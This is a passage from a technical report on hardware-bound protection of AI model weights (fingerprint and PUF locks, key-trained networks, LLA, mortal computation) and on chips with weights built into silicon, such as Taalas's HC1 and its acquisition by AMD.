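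In the pruning tests, the permitted version appears to be the dense model, which any GPU with enough memory can run. A thief could therefore run the model but could not save money by pruning it. If the permitted version needs a special chip, the thief can imitate that chip's arithmetic in software. This slowed OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens per second with sparse arithmetic, and from 3,505 to 1,865 with 8-bit integers.

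That is a weak deterrent. Even at double RAND's 2024 price for inference, a thief could generate more than 7 trillion tokens before the cost of running the model matched the cost of training it. A soft lock might matter more on a phone or in a car, where a model that runs at half speed may be too slow to use.

A thief can also try to remove the lock. Retraining restored most of the accuracy of models locked at 50% sparsity after about five passes through the training data, but models locked at 5% or 25% did not fully recover. Adding random noise to the weights, which takes almost no computation, sometimes restored much of the accuracy and sometimes barely helped, so a developer would have to test each lock against this attack.

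### Hard locks and the clock fingerprint

A hard lock uses a fingerprint, a value that the authorised device can reproduce and other devices can't. The developer scrambles the weights with the fingerprint as the key and ships only the scrambled version. When the model loads, the device measures its own fingerprint and uses it to unscramble the weights.

The simplest fingerprint in the study is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers together repeatedly. Clifford and colleagues write this number as five hexadecimal digits of 4 bits each, so a thief needs at most $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ guesses to find it.

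The time it takes to test each guessed key depends on how the weights were scrambled. With AES, the standard cipher from the previous section, decrypting the file with a wrong key produces uniformly random bytes. Real weights cluster around zero, so an attacker can rule out a wrong key with a quick statistical check, without running the model.

Shuffling the weights in an order derived from the fingerprint prevents this shortcut. Every order contains the same numbers, so the thief has to run the model after each guess to see whether it works. Shuffling reveals the values of the weights, but working out their order directly would be far harder than guessing a 20-bit key.

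The team's third method hides the values as well. Before encrypting, it replaces each weight $X$ by its rank in the distribution of all the weights. If the weights follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the replacement is

$$Y = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)\right]$$

where erf is the error function, a standard function for calculating areas under a bell curve. The values of $Y$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. When a thief decrypts them with the wrong key and reverses the formula, the result is a plausible bell curve of wrong weights. In practice, a few very large weights rounded to exactly 0 or 1 and came back as infinities, which ruined the model. The team replaced the formula with a lookup table built from the real weights.

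Clifford and colleagues timed a guess for each method on ResNet18, a small network with just over 10 million weights. Multiplying by the number of possible keys gives the time for a full search:

| Scrambling method | Processor time per guess | Time for all 20-bit keys |
|---|---|---|
| AES | 0.3 seconds | 3.6 days |
| AES with hidden distribution | 1.3 seconds | 16 days |
| Shuffling | 2.7 seconds | 33 days |

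With a hundred processor cores, a thief could finish the 33-day search in about eight hours. Each guess would take longer to test on a larger model, because the thief would have to run the model each time. But a few words of output are probably enough to recognise gibberish.

These times also assume that all million values are equally likely, but GPUs of the same family often share a fingerprint. An appendix to the paper lists 17 GPU models with various software versions, and they have only ten different values between them. A thief with that list would need at most ten guesses, or 27 seconds on ResNet18 with the slowest method. The team expected the real number of possibilities to be considerable but said that measuring it would take a large experiment. Their list suggests that it is small for common GPUs.

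The fingerprint can also change on an authorised machine. NVIDIA's H100 NVL gave different values with an older and a newer version of its AI software, so a routine update could lock out a paying customer.

The study's finite-precision fingerprint also identifies a product rather than an individual device, so anyone who can buy or rent that product can measure it. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order varies with the GPU model and software version, and the fingerprint is a hash of the resulting rounding errors. GPUs of the same model running the same software had the same fingerprint.

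### Why a PUF is stronger

A PUF can give each chip its own secret of at least 256 bits, so buying another chip of the same model doesn't help the thief. At 0.3 seconds per guess, trying all $2^{256}$ keys would take more than $10^{76}$ seconds, while the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Plain AES is then enough, even though the thief can check each guess quickly. Shuffling makes each guess take nine times as long as with plain AES, which is equivalent to adding about three bits to the key, whereas using a PUF instead of the clock adds at least 236 bits.

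None of the hard locks slows the model once it has loaded. Unscrambling ResNet18 took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds with unoptimised code, and the time should grow in proportion to the number of weights. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights would take about 4 to 36 minutes to load, though better code could presumably reduce this a lot.

Clifford and colleagues write that none of their locks provides security on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and the right access could get around them. Their threat model excludes skilled side-channel attackers and anyone with physical access to the authorised device, which includes the customer. To run the model, the device has to restore the original weights in memory, where the customer may be able to copy them, as Naskar did on the Jetson. In terms of the three properties from the first section, a hard lock provides binding for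 a file stolen in transit but not secrecy from the device's owner.

### Getting a secret out of an ordinary chip

Most computers already contain a circuit that can serve as a physically unclonable function (PUF). Static memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside processors, stores each bit in a cell, a small circuit with two stable states. When the power comes on, each cell settles into 0 or 1, and tiny differences between its transistors usually tip it the same way. The pattern of starting values varies from chip to chip, and even the manufacturer can't choose it. This pattern can serve as a secret that the chip doesn't need to store while it is off, which makes physical extraction harder, as *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) explains.

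*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveys 37 designs that obtain a PUF from existing hardware through software alone. In the designs based on SRAM's starting values, two chips typically differ in 43% to 51% of their bits, close to the ideal of 50%. Two readings of the same chip differ in up to about 10% of bits.

Even that small amount of noise is too much for encryption, where one wrong bit in the key ruins the result. Clifford and colleagues estimate an error rate of 5% for SRAM, which would put about 13 errors in a 256-bit key. A fuzzy extractor corrects errors in later readings using extra data stored when the developer first registers the chip. This data reveals a little about the secret, and Li and Merchant found that few studies measure how much secrecy remains.

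Access to SRAM's starting values is a bigger obstacle. Software can normally read them only as the machine starts, before anything overwrites them. That could be enough for a model lock, which needs the key only when the model loads, but the chip's built-in software, or firmware, has to capture the values and pass them on. Earlier researchers found usable patterns in the shared memory of NVIDIA GPUs, but Clifford and colleagues note in a 2025 poster that the firmware support is missing. Developers therefore can't yet use the strongest lock in their study on ordinary GPUs.

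Other components have different drawbacks. Dynamic memory (DRAM), a computer's main memory, loses data unless the machine refreshes it, and the cells that fade first form a device-specific pattern, which takes one to six minutes to produce. Reading DRAM faster than its specification allows produces a pattern of errors in 3 to 90 milliseconds, and Li and Merchant consider this the most practical memory-based method for a running machine. This method works only where software can control the memory's timing. Overclocking a processor until it produces characteristic errors is faster still, but nobody has shown this on an unmodified commercial processor.

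Li and Merchant warn that if software can read a PUF, an attacker who controls the operating system or a driver may be able to query it repeatedly, record the answers and replay them. The customer usually controls the operating system. A dedicated circuit can avoid this problem by keeping the secret away from software. Li and Merchant describe a design in which the chip uses its PUF to regenerate the key and decrypts the weights inside the memory that also does the arithmetic, but this requires a new chip.

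### Building a key into the network

Researchers had tried to lock models before Clifford and colleagues, mostly by giving the network a secret key during training. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, called their version the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN). A neuron in a network adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $z$ and then applies a simple function $g$. HPNN gives each of a set of chosen neurons a key bit $k$, which is 0 or 1, and changes the neuron's output to

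$$g\bigl((-1)^k z\bigr)$$

A key bit of 1 flips the sign of $z$. The developer trains the whole network with these flips in place and can then publish the weights. A chip that holds the key applies the right flips, but on any other machine the signs are wrong. In tests on several networks and datasets, accuracy fell by 73% to 80% under unauthorised use. The team reported that the lock withstood fine-tuning, which means further training on a modest amount of data.

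*Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes EdgePro, a system that picks 5% of the neurons in each layer at random and replaces their outputs with secret constants. It also multiplies each layer's output by a secret factor. Training uses correct labels when these "passwords" are in place and random wrong labels when they are not.

Eleven of the twelve image models that Chen and colleagues tested lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when run with the passwords. Without them, the models did little better than guessing. The device has to protect only the passwords, not the whole model. Inference took 36.5% longer on average.

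The team then attacked its own lock. With one locked neuron in a small digit-reading network, breaking the lock took between 16 seconds and 28 minutes, partly because changing a different neuron sometimes had nearly the same effect. With two locked neurons, the search took 13 hours when the attacker knew which layers to search, and otherwise ran out of time. A large model has thousands of locked neurons, so this kind of search looks hopeless. But an attacker who can watch an authorised device has an easier option, which is to record the network's neurons on a few different inputs. The locked ones should stand out because their output never changes. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the device's memory at any time, but their experiments don't include this attack.

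*Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024), from the Austrian research centre SCCH, describes a prototype for models that control production machines. The prototype encrypts only the most influential weights and decrypts them as the model runs, which keeps the slowdown small. It derives the key from the machine's own hardware using a physical unclonable function (PUF), so a cloned machine performs badly. SCCH names fine-tuning as a major threat, since a thief gets most of the model unencrypted and has to relearn only the missing part.

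### Locks for large language models

HPNN's sign flips don't work well on large language models, which contain so much redundancy that damage in a few places barely affects them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, cite a study in which removing a quarter of the layers from Meta's Llama 2 13B only slightly reduced its performance. When they applied an HPNN-style lock to four language models of 4 to 8 billion weights, most settings degraded the models only slightly.

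Their own lock, LLA, targets outliers, a few internal values that grow abnormally large and matter far more than the rest. It works like this:

1. The developer finds the first block of the network where outliers appear and picks the neurons that contribute most to them.
2. A rotation mixes the values of these neurons, so that each mixed value carries a similar share of the important information. Without this step, an attacker could recover the few neurons that matter and ignore the others.
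3. A secret order shuffles the mixed values in groups of 16. The developer rearranges the next weight matrix to match.

The locked part of the network computes

$$Y = \sigma(X\,\tilde{W}_{\text{up}})\;R\,K\;\tilde{W}_{\text{down}}$$

where $X$ is the input, $\sigma$ is the network's usual simple function, $R$ is the rotation and $K$ is the secret shuffle. The altered matrix $\tilde{W}_{\text{down}}$ already contains the reverse of both, so they cancel out. Suppose that $K$ turns the values $(a, b, c, d)$ into $(c, a, d, b)$. The developer puts the rows of the next matrix in the order $c, a, d, b$ too, and every value meets its own row. On a machine without $K$, the value $a$ meets the row meant for $c$, and the output is wrong.

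A small switching circuit in the accelerator applies the shuffle to the values as they leave the multiplication unit. The weights stay scrambled even while the model runs, so an owner who copies them from memory can't use them elsewhere. This is an advantage over the hard locks of Clifford and colleagues, which restore the original weights. LLA made all four models unusable without the key in every setting tested. With 7,168 key bits, it added less than 0.1% to the number of arithmetic operations.

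Guessing the key at random is hopeless, so Li and colleagues tested attackers who improve a guess gradually. The attacker compares the locked model's output with a working copy's and adjusts $K$ to reduce the difference, much as in ordinary training. The attacks returned at most 86% of the neurons to their right places when 256 were locked, and at most 38% when 8,192 were. When the researchers replaced the shuffle with HPNN-style sign flips, the attack recovered the entire key of one 4-billion-weight model. Sign flips are therefore a poor lock for language models, because they often do little damage and attackers can sometimes undo them completely.

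The evidence for LLA is encouraging but thin. Each attack was limited to two hours on a workstation with a single GPU, which is very little effort for a model worth stealing. Li and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough computing power could use the outputs of a working copy to train a replacement for the locked block. In the largest model of the older design they tested, the two locked matrices hold about 134 million weights, less than 2% of the total, so the attacker would have far less to relearn than a whole model.

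LLA also assumes that the attacker can't run other models on the authorised chip. Otherwise, someone could feed the chip a simple matrix designed to expose the shuffle. An owner who recorded the values just after the shuffle could probably also work out $K$, because the published weights are enough to calculate the same values before the shuffle.

A lock can also work in the opposite direction, so that a device accepts only certain models. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) embeds a watermark, a hidden recognisable pattern, in the internal values of a language model. A TEE on the device checks for the pattern to confirm that the model is authorised. The scheme is meant to protect the device maker's hardware from unauthorised use, and it does not stop a thief from running the model on another machine.

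### Chips aged on purpose

*Older and Wiser* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a lock that relies on transistor wear. It uses chips that do analogue computation inside SRAM. Each memory cell holds one bit of a weight and contributes a small voltage, and a column of cells adds up these voltages to produce the sum that a layer needs. Running a transistor at too high a voltage ages it and weakens its contribution. At 2 volts, a large change takes about 15 days.

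The manufacturer ages a random selection of cells in this way, so that each of them contributes only 24% of the normal voltage, for example. In simplified form, a column then computes

$$\sum_i m_i\, w_i\, x_i$$

where $w_i$ is the stored weight bit, $x_i$ the input, and $m_i$ is 1 for a fresh cell and 0.24 for an aged one. The developer fine-tunes the model to do well with this pattern of $m_i$ and badly when every $m_i$ is 1. The loss resembles the soft lock of Clifford and colleagues, but it subtracts the unauthorised error instead of steering it towards a target.

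The team simulated the approach but didn't build a chip. In the simulations, image models kept nearly their original accuracy on the aged chip and fell to about 10%, no better than random guessing, on a fresh one. Ten years of normal use should lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. The approach needs no extra circuits and doesn't slow the model.

Lin and colleagues overstate the difficulty of an attack. They argue that an attacker would have to find out which cells are aged, and that a chip with a million cells has $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible patterns, but the attacker may not need the exact pattern. Gradual search found the whole key of an HPNN-style lock without trying every combination, and it might find a good enough pattern here too. They also assume that the attacker has no data for retraining, which would rule out many such attacks but is hard to guarantee.

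To fine-tune the model, the developer reads the ageing pattern from the chip and simulates it on ordinary computers, so a copy of the pattern also exists outside the chip. Anyone who steals this copy along with the weights can run the same simulation. The developer therefore has to protect it like any other key.

### Mortal computation

If the device learns by itself, nobody needs a map. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described this idea in a December 2022 paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, and called it mortal computation because the knowledge dies with the hardware. His main aim was to save energy, not to prevent theft.

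Digital chips spend a lot of energy on making every copy behave identically. An analogue chip can multiply far more cheaply. If a weight is a conductance $G$, which measures how easily current flows, and an input is a voltage $V$, the current through the component is $G \times V$. Currents that meet on a wire add up by themselves:

$$I = \sum_i G_i V_i$$

This is one row of the product $Wx$, computed without digital arithmetic. But the components vary from chip to chip, so identical settings give different results. Hinton proposed accepting the variation and training each chip's weights to suit its own imperfections. Those weights would be of little use on another chip.

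The usual training method, backpropagation, works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight affected the error. For this it needs an accurate description of what the network computed, which is hard to get for a chip full of unknown imperfections. Hinton's alternative runs the network forwards twice. On real data, each layer adjusts its weights to make its activity higher, and on false data to make it lower. The activity of a layer can be the sum of the squares of its neurons' outputs, and the layer treats its input as real with probability

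$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_j y_j^2 - \theta\right)}}$$

where $y_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ and $\theta$ is a threshold. No layer needs to know exactly what the others do. On handwritten digits, the method made about 1.4% errors, similar to comparable networks trained by backpropagation, but it did somewhat worse on colour photographs. Hinton ran these tests on digital computers and left open whether the method would work for large networks.

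If a mortal model learned on its final chip, the training machines would never hold an ordinary weight file for an insider to copy. A thief would have to take the chip or measure its components precisely enough to imitate it.

The developer would face the same difficulty. Hinton proposed using distillation to train a new chip on the old chip's outputs. The new chip learns to match the probabilities that the old one gives to wrong answers, as well as its choice of the right one, because the probabilities of wrong answers show how the old chip generalises. The copy is only approximate. Hinton acknowledged that identical digital copies can share what they learn much faster by exchanging weights. A company that serves millions of people from thousands of chips would have to train every chip and couldn't simply restore a broken one from a backup.

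Physical neural networks use a physical process to do part of the computation, and experiments with them have shown that training can work around imperfect hardware. In *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation* (2022), Wright, Onodera and colleagues trained three systems, based on light, an electronic circuit and a vibrating metal plate. They ran each network forwards on the real device and used an approximate digital model for the backward step. The systems classified handwritten digits with about 97%, 93% and 87% accuracy respectively, though the optical system relied partly on digital computation.

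Larger analogue chips have mostly taken a different route. In 2023, an IBM team trained a speech-recognition network in software, then wrote its 45 million weights to five analogue chips and ran it there. An ordinary file of the weights therefore still existed. The network had about half of one percent as many weights as the Llama model that Taalas built into silicon.

In *Analog Foundation Models*, a 2025 paper, researchers at IBM and ETH Zurich trained language models of roughly 1 and 4 billion weights to tolerate simulated noise from analogue hardware. Their goal is nearly the opposite of mortal computation, since a manufacturer wants one set of weights to work on every chip it sells. If this succeeds, analogue chips could save energy without binding the model to a device, and a stolen copy of the weights would run on any of them.

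## Weights built into the chip

A digital chip can also hold a model permanently. The manufacturer builds the weights into the physical layout, so every chip made from that layout runs the same model and gives the same results, without the chip-to-chip variation of analogue hardware. Companies and researchers designed these hardwired models mainly to make inference faster and cheaper.

### What it costs to move weights

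Because an ordinary AI processor rereads the weights from memory for every token, a single user's speed has a limit:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes of weights read per token}}$$

NVIDIA's H100 can read 3.35 TB per second from memory. Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, and the chip has to read all the weights to generate each token, so one user gets at most about 210 tokens per second, or about 840 at 4 bits per weight. Faster arithmetic units would not help, because the limit is how fast the chip can read the weights.

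Moving the weights also uses most of the energy. Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, assumes that reading one bit from memory takes 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, or 14 GB, each token then costs

$$14 \times 10^9 \times 8 \times 20 \times 10^{-12} \approx 2.24 \text{ joules}$$

before the processor has done any arithmetic. In Li's model of a GPU with 8-bit weights, fetching a weight takes 160 picojoules and moving it across the chip takes 40. Multiplying by it and adding the result takes 1.

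These figures assume one user. A GPU that serves 100 people at once can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Commercial services rely on this to keep costs down, though each user then gets tokens more slowly. Hardwiring therefore helps most when someone needs very fast answers or when a device has only one user.

### From a stored bit to a multiplication

A chip has transistors at the bottom and many layers of metal wiring above them. The factory forms each layer with a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. In a mask ROM, part of this pattern encodes the stored data.

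Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ROMA*, describe the standard circuit as a grid with one row for each address and one column for each output bit. A transistor sits at every crossing. If the wiring connects it, the stored bit is 1, and if not, the bit is 0. To read an address, the chip switches on that row, and column $j$ gives

$$R_j = \bigvee_i \left(A_i \wedge M_{ij}\right)$$

where $A_i$ is 1 only for the selected row, $M_{ij}$ is the stored bit, $\wedge$ means "and" and $\bigvee$ means "or" across all the rows. This takes one transistor per bit. SRAM usually takes six, and its cells are about three times as large in the 7-nanometre process that Wang and colleagues used.

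The ROM can sit right beside the arithmetic circuits, so the weights travel a tiny distance. Designers can go further and merge storage with multiplication. If a weight is always 7, the chip doesn't need a circuit that can multiply by any number, because

$$7x = 8x - x$$

and multiplying a binary number by 8 only moves its digits three places. Wires can do that, so one subtraction is left. Similarly, $0.375x = x/4 + x/8$ takes one addition. Li estimates 16 logic gates for this, compared with 250 for a general multiplier.

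Another method uses the small number of values that a rounded weight can have. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so a chip can first add up all the inputs that share a value and multiply afterwards:

$$\sum_i w_i x_i = \sum_{v} v \left(\sum_{i:\,w_i = v} x_i\right)$$

For inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ with weights 3, 5 and 3, the chip computes $3(a+c) + 5b$. The wiring encodes each input's weight by connecting the input to a particular adder. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) presents a design of this type, the HNLPU, which stores the weights in the upper layers of metal.

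Each layer's results then pass through ordinary logic that computes the model's simple fixed functions, and from there to the next layer's circuits. *How Taalas "prints" LLM onto a chip* (2026), a programmer's explanation pieced together from public information, contrasts this with a GPU, which fetches one layer's weights, saves the result to memory, and repeats the process for the next layer.

### What stays writable

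A chip can't hardwire everything, because it also needs writable memory for the conversation. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the chip stores in the KV cache and uses when processing later tokens. By Li's figures, Llama 2 7B needs 16 KB per layer for each token, or 512 KB across its 32 layers. A conversation of 4,000 tokens therefore needs about 2 GB, more than half the size of the model's weights at 4 bits each. Many newer models need much less per token, but memory for the conversation remains a serious constraint on a chip with no external memory.

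In Li's design, the host computer holds the cache and does the calculations that use it. Only 832 KB per token passes between the computer and the chip, which an ordinary USB 3.0 port can handle. The chip would need 64 microseconds per token, but a laptop processor would take 50 to 100 milliseconds for its share, limiting output to 10 to 20 tokens per second.

Wang and colleagues instead keep the cache on the chip, in 288 MB of SRAM that also holds adapters. In their simulations, the chip generated about 20,000 tokens per second after a 256-token prompt but about 8,500 after a 2,000-token prompt, because each new token required processing more earlier text.

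An adapter changes a hardwired model's behaviour without changing the ROM. The common type, LoRA, adds the product of two small matrices to a layer:

$$y = Wx + B(Ax)$$

The main weights, $W$, stay in ROM, and the chip loads $A$ and $B$ into SRAM. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, in which $A$ has 16 rows and $B$ has 16 columns, adds 131,072 weights, or 0.8%. A phone could hold one hardwired model and switch between adapters for different tasks, such as summarising email. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, raising the rank from 16 to 64 slowed prompt processing by less than 5%.

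An adapter is small, but it can change a model's behaviour considerably, including its refusals. To make the safeguards last, a developer would need a chip that accepts only adapters with the developer's digital signature. The adapter also remains an ordinary file that somebody can copy, although it is of little use without the matching main weights.

### Taalas's HC1

In February 2026, Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, presented its first chip, the HC1, which has Llama 3.1 8B built into it. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, the chip is made in TSMC's 6-nanometre process and has 53 billion transistors and an area of 815 mm², close to the largest that current equipment can print. It stores the weights in mask ROM, and the KV cache and adapters in SRAM. A card with one chip draws about 200 watts, and a server with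 ten cards draws 2,500 watts.

Ljubisa Bajic, Taalas's chief executive, told The Next Platform that a single transistor both stores a 4-bit weight and does the multiplication. Taalas keeps the method secret, but Wang and colleagues describe a ROM in which one transistor stores four bits. Their design treats four rows of the ROM as a block. Four bits can form only 16 patterns, so the circuit prepares the outputs for all 16, and one transistor per column connects to the right one. If a circuit instead prepared the 16 possible products of an input and a 4-bit weight, a single transistor could select the result of a multiplication in the same way. This is a guess about Taalas's method, but the chip has only 6.6 transistors per weight, including those for its working memory, so it clearly doesn't have an ordinary multiplier for each weight.

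The performance figures come from Taalas. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic claims 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times the previous best, at a twentieth of the cost to build and a tenth of the power. The company's tests used 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At 17,000 tokens per second, the chip takes 59 microseconds per token, or less than 2 microseconds for each of Llama's 32 layers. To match this speed, a GPU reading a 4 GB model for each token would need a memory bandwidth of 68 TB per second, about 20 times that of an H100.

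Taalas also ran the tests of NVIDIA's chips, while the figures for other rivals came from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), Taalas claimed 73 times the speed of NVIDIA's H200. That implies about 230 tokens per second for the H200, roughly the speed expected with 16-bit weights. A GPU runs faster when each weight is stored in fewer bits, so part of the gap may come from rounding the weights rather than building them into silicon.

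AI Central's *Hardwired*, a March 2026 commentary, noted that nobody had yet published independent tests. Outsiders could, however, try a public chatbot. Willison (2026) didn't post a video of it in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* because it was so fast that the video would have looked like a screenshot. The demo makes the speed claim believable, but website users can't measure the chip's power use or manufacturing cost.

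HC1 also produces somewhat worse output than a GPU, as Bajic acknowledges, because it stores weights at low precision. Taalas began the design before the industry had standard formats for such weights, so it used its own 3-bit format along with some 6-bit weights. AI Central reports that Heise, a German technology publisher, considered the lower quality a concern for anything more demanding than casual conversation. Taalas plans to use standard 4-bit weights in its next chip, HC2.

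Building weights into the chip may reduce cost much less than it increases speed. AI Central gives Taalas's claimed cost as 0.75 cents per million tokens, compared with about 2 cents for similar open models on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The difference is less than threefold, probably because a GPU can serve many users each time it reads its weights.

Taalas says it can build in a different model by changing only two of the chip's more than 100 layers, and can have working cards about two months after receiving the weights. The company has publicly shown only the Llama chip, so outsiders haven't been able to check the two-month claim.

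### The sale to AMD

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas. The purchase closed on 17 November, according to the German financial report *AMD-Aktie* (2026). AMD hasn't disclosed the price. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, put it at up to $2.9 billion, including $1.4 billion that depends on future conditions, but did not make the source of these figures clear.

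AMD plans to use the technology alongside its Instinct GPUs. It hasn't said which products will contain it or when they will go on sale. In July, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said she expected GPUs to keep most of the market because they can run newly developed models (Asianet Newsable, *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas*). The analyst firm Futurum, in *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026), thinks AMD was also paying for the two-month design cycle and a team that already knew AMD's products. Several of Taalas's engineers, including all three founders, had worked at AMD.

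Taalas planned to run a medium-sized reasoning model on HC1 hardware in its laboratory by spring 2026 and to offer a frontier model on HC2 chips in the winter. In August, SiliconANGLE gave results only for HC1 and described HC2 as a design aimed at models of about 20 billion weights. The iXBT report in November gave no newer results.

### Larger models need many different chips

HC1 holds 8 billion weights. DeepSeek R1, a much larger open model that Taalas has used in its comparisons, has 671 billion, so it would need

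$$671 / 8 \approx 84 \text{ chips}$$

These would fill more than eight ten-card servers and draw about 21 kilowatts. The Next Platform guessed that Taalas's comparison assumed only about 35 cards, with 19 billion weights on each. That roughly matches the 20 billion weights per chip that Taalas expects from its next generation, at which the model would need 34 chips. Using only 30 chips would require slightly more than 22 billion weights on each.

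The DeepSeek figures were almost certainly projections. When Taalas presented them in February, HC1 existed only with Llama built in, and the company did not expect to have a frontier model in silicon until the following winter.

HC2 can't reach 20 billion by being larger, because HC1 is already close to the maximum size. It has to fit about two and a half times as many weights into each square millimetre. Two academic designs help to show how ambitious that is:

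| Design | Process | Weights on one chip | Chip area | Weights per mm² | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 | 6 nm | 8 billion (3 and 6 bits) | 815 mm² | 9.8 million | Working chip |
| HNLPU | 5 nm | 7.5 billion (4 bits) | 827 mm² | 9.1 million | Completed layout, simulated |
| ROMA | 7 nm | 3 billion (4 bits) | 504 mm² | 6.0 million | Circuit design, simulated |
| ROMA | 7 nm | 8 billion (2 bits) | 504 mm² | 15.9 million | Circuit design, simulated |

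HC1's density is credible because it is in line with the others. If HC2 is as large as HC1, Taalas's target for it comes to about 25 million 4-bit weights per mm², far more than any design in the table.

When a model is split across chips, each chip holds a different part of it, so Taalas would have to make 34 different pairs of masks for 34 chips. If a chip failed, only an identical one could replace it, so an operator would need spares of all 34.

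Many large models have another disadvantage here, because they consist of separate "experts" and use only a few for each token. The open model that HNLPU would run, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, uses 4 of the 128 experts in each layer. A GPU can leave the unused experts in relatively cheap memory. A hardwired chip gives every expert its own circuits, most of which are idle at any moment. Idle circuits use little power, but the manufacturer still has to pay for the silicon.

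### What a set of masks costs

HNLPU's designers estimated that building gpt-oss 120B into the transistor layers would require over $6 billion worth of masks. Weights stored in transistors take up about 15 times as much area as weights stored in HNLPU's wiring, so the model would spread over roughly 200 chips. Each chip would need its own full set of masks, at about $30 million a set.

Moving the weights into the upper wiring reduces the number of chips to 16, and all of them can share 60 of the 70 masks. The shared masks include every one used for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the expensive process that prints a chip's finest details. The estimated cost of masks falls to $65 million. A later model with the same architecture needs only new upper wiring, which costs about $37 million. The factory could make the lower layers in advance and keep the unfinished wafers until the weights arrive.

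Masks are only part of the bill. The paper's cost table puts the first HNLPU at $184 million, including design tools, wafers, testing and packaging, although its abstract gives a lower range of $59 million to $124 million for development. Estimates for other models show that the cost rises more slowly than the number of weights:

| Model | Weights | Estimated first cost | Cost per billion weights |
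|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | $38 million | $4.8 million |
| QwQ | 32 billion | $69 million | $2.2 million |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | $184 million | $1.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | $353 million | $0.5 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | $462 million | $0.5 million |

The estimate for Llama is close to the $30 million Taalas says it spent to bring HC1 to launch, though the two figures cover somewhat different costs.

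HNLPU's promised savings are harder to accept. In simulation, the 16 chips together produced about 250,000 tokens per second while handling up to 216 conversations at once, or about 1,160 tokens per second for each user. The team measured only 45 tokens per second on an H100, which looks far too low. The model uses about 5 billion weights per token, or 2.5 GB at 4 bits each, and an H100 can read that much more than 1,000 times per second. Serving many users at once should make the total even higher.

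The financial comparison depends on this measurement. In that comparison, a rack of eight HNLPU systems delivers 8.6 times as much output per dollar as 10,000 H100s over three years, even if the owner updates the model every year. If each H100 really produced ten times as many tokens, the advantage would disappear.

### Cheaper and smaller designs

Li proposes much cheaper chips made in an old 28-nanometre process, for which a set of masks costs $2 million to $3 million. The design would put a model with 1.1 billion weights on a single 520 mm² chip and Llama 2 7B on eight smaller ones. The estimated manufacturing cost, excluding masks, is about $64 for the smaller model and $165 for the larger.

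These estimates are not reliable. Li first calculates that storing the bits of the small model takes 528 mm², and that wiring and control circuits bring the total to 850 mm². The final figure of 520 mm², which Li attributes to "optimized synthesis", is smaller than the 528 mm² needed for the bits alone. At 850 mm², the chip would be larger than HC1 and probably too large to make in one piece.

The number of gates is an even bigger problem. Li's design gives each weight its own circuit of 243 gates, so 1.1 billion weights would need about 267 billion gates. HC1, a larger chip made in a much newer process, has 53 billion transistors, and a single gate takes several transistors. The area estimate assumes the weights are packed as densely as bits in a ROM, which would leave almost no room for these circuits.

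Li also tested the idea on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. In a comparison of 64 multipliers, the hardwired ones used 45% less logic than ordinary ones. But a complete hardwired network with 16,384 weights needed 15 times as much logic as the ordinary version and didn't fit on the FPGA, because it needs a separate multiplier for every weight, while the ordinary version can reuse a few. Hardwiring a large model therefore requires a very compact way to multiply, such as the one Taalas claims to have.

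Simpler weights also save space. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a model whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the chip subtracts, ignores or adds each input. Its ROM fits two weights on one transistor. According to the paper, earlier chips of this type would have needed more than 1,000 cm² of silicon for a 7-billion-weight model, over 100 times the area of HC1. However, the developer has to train the model for this format from the start, so BitROM can't simply use an existing model like Llama.

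### Do models age faster than the chips pay off?

AI models go out of date quickly, and a hardwired chip can't run the replacement. Llama 3.1 8B came out in July 2024, so it was 19 months old when Taalas presented HC1. Li notes that Meta had released Llama 3.1 only three months after Llama 3. According to AI Central, by March 2026 a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B could run slowly on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobbyist computer.

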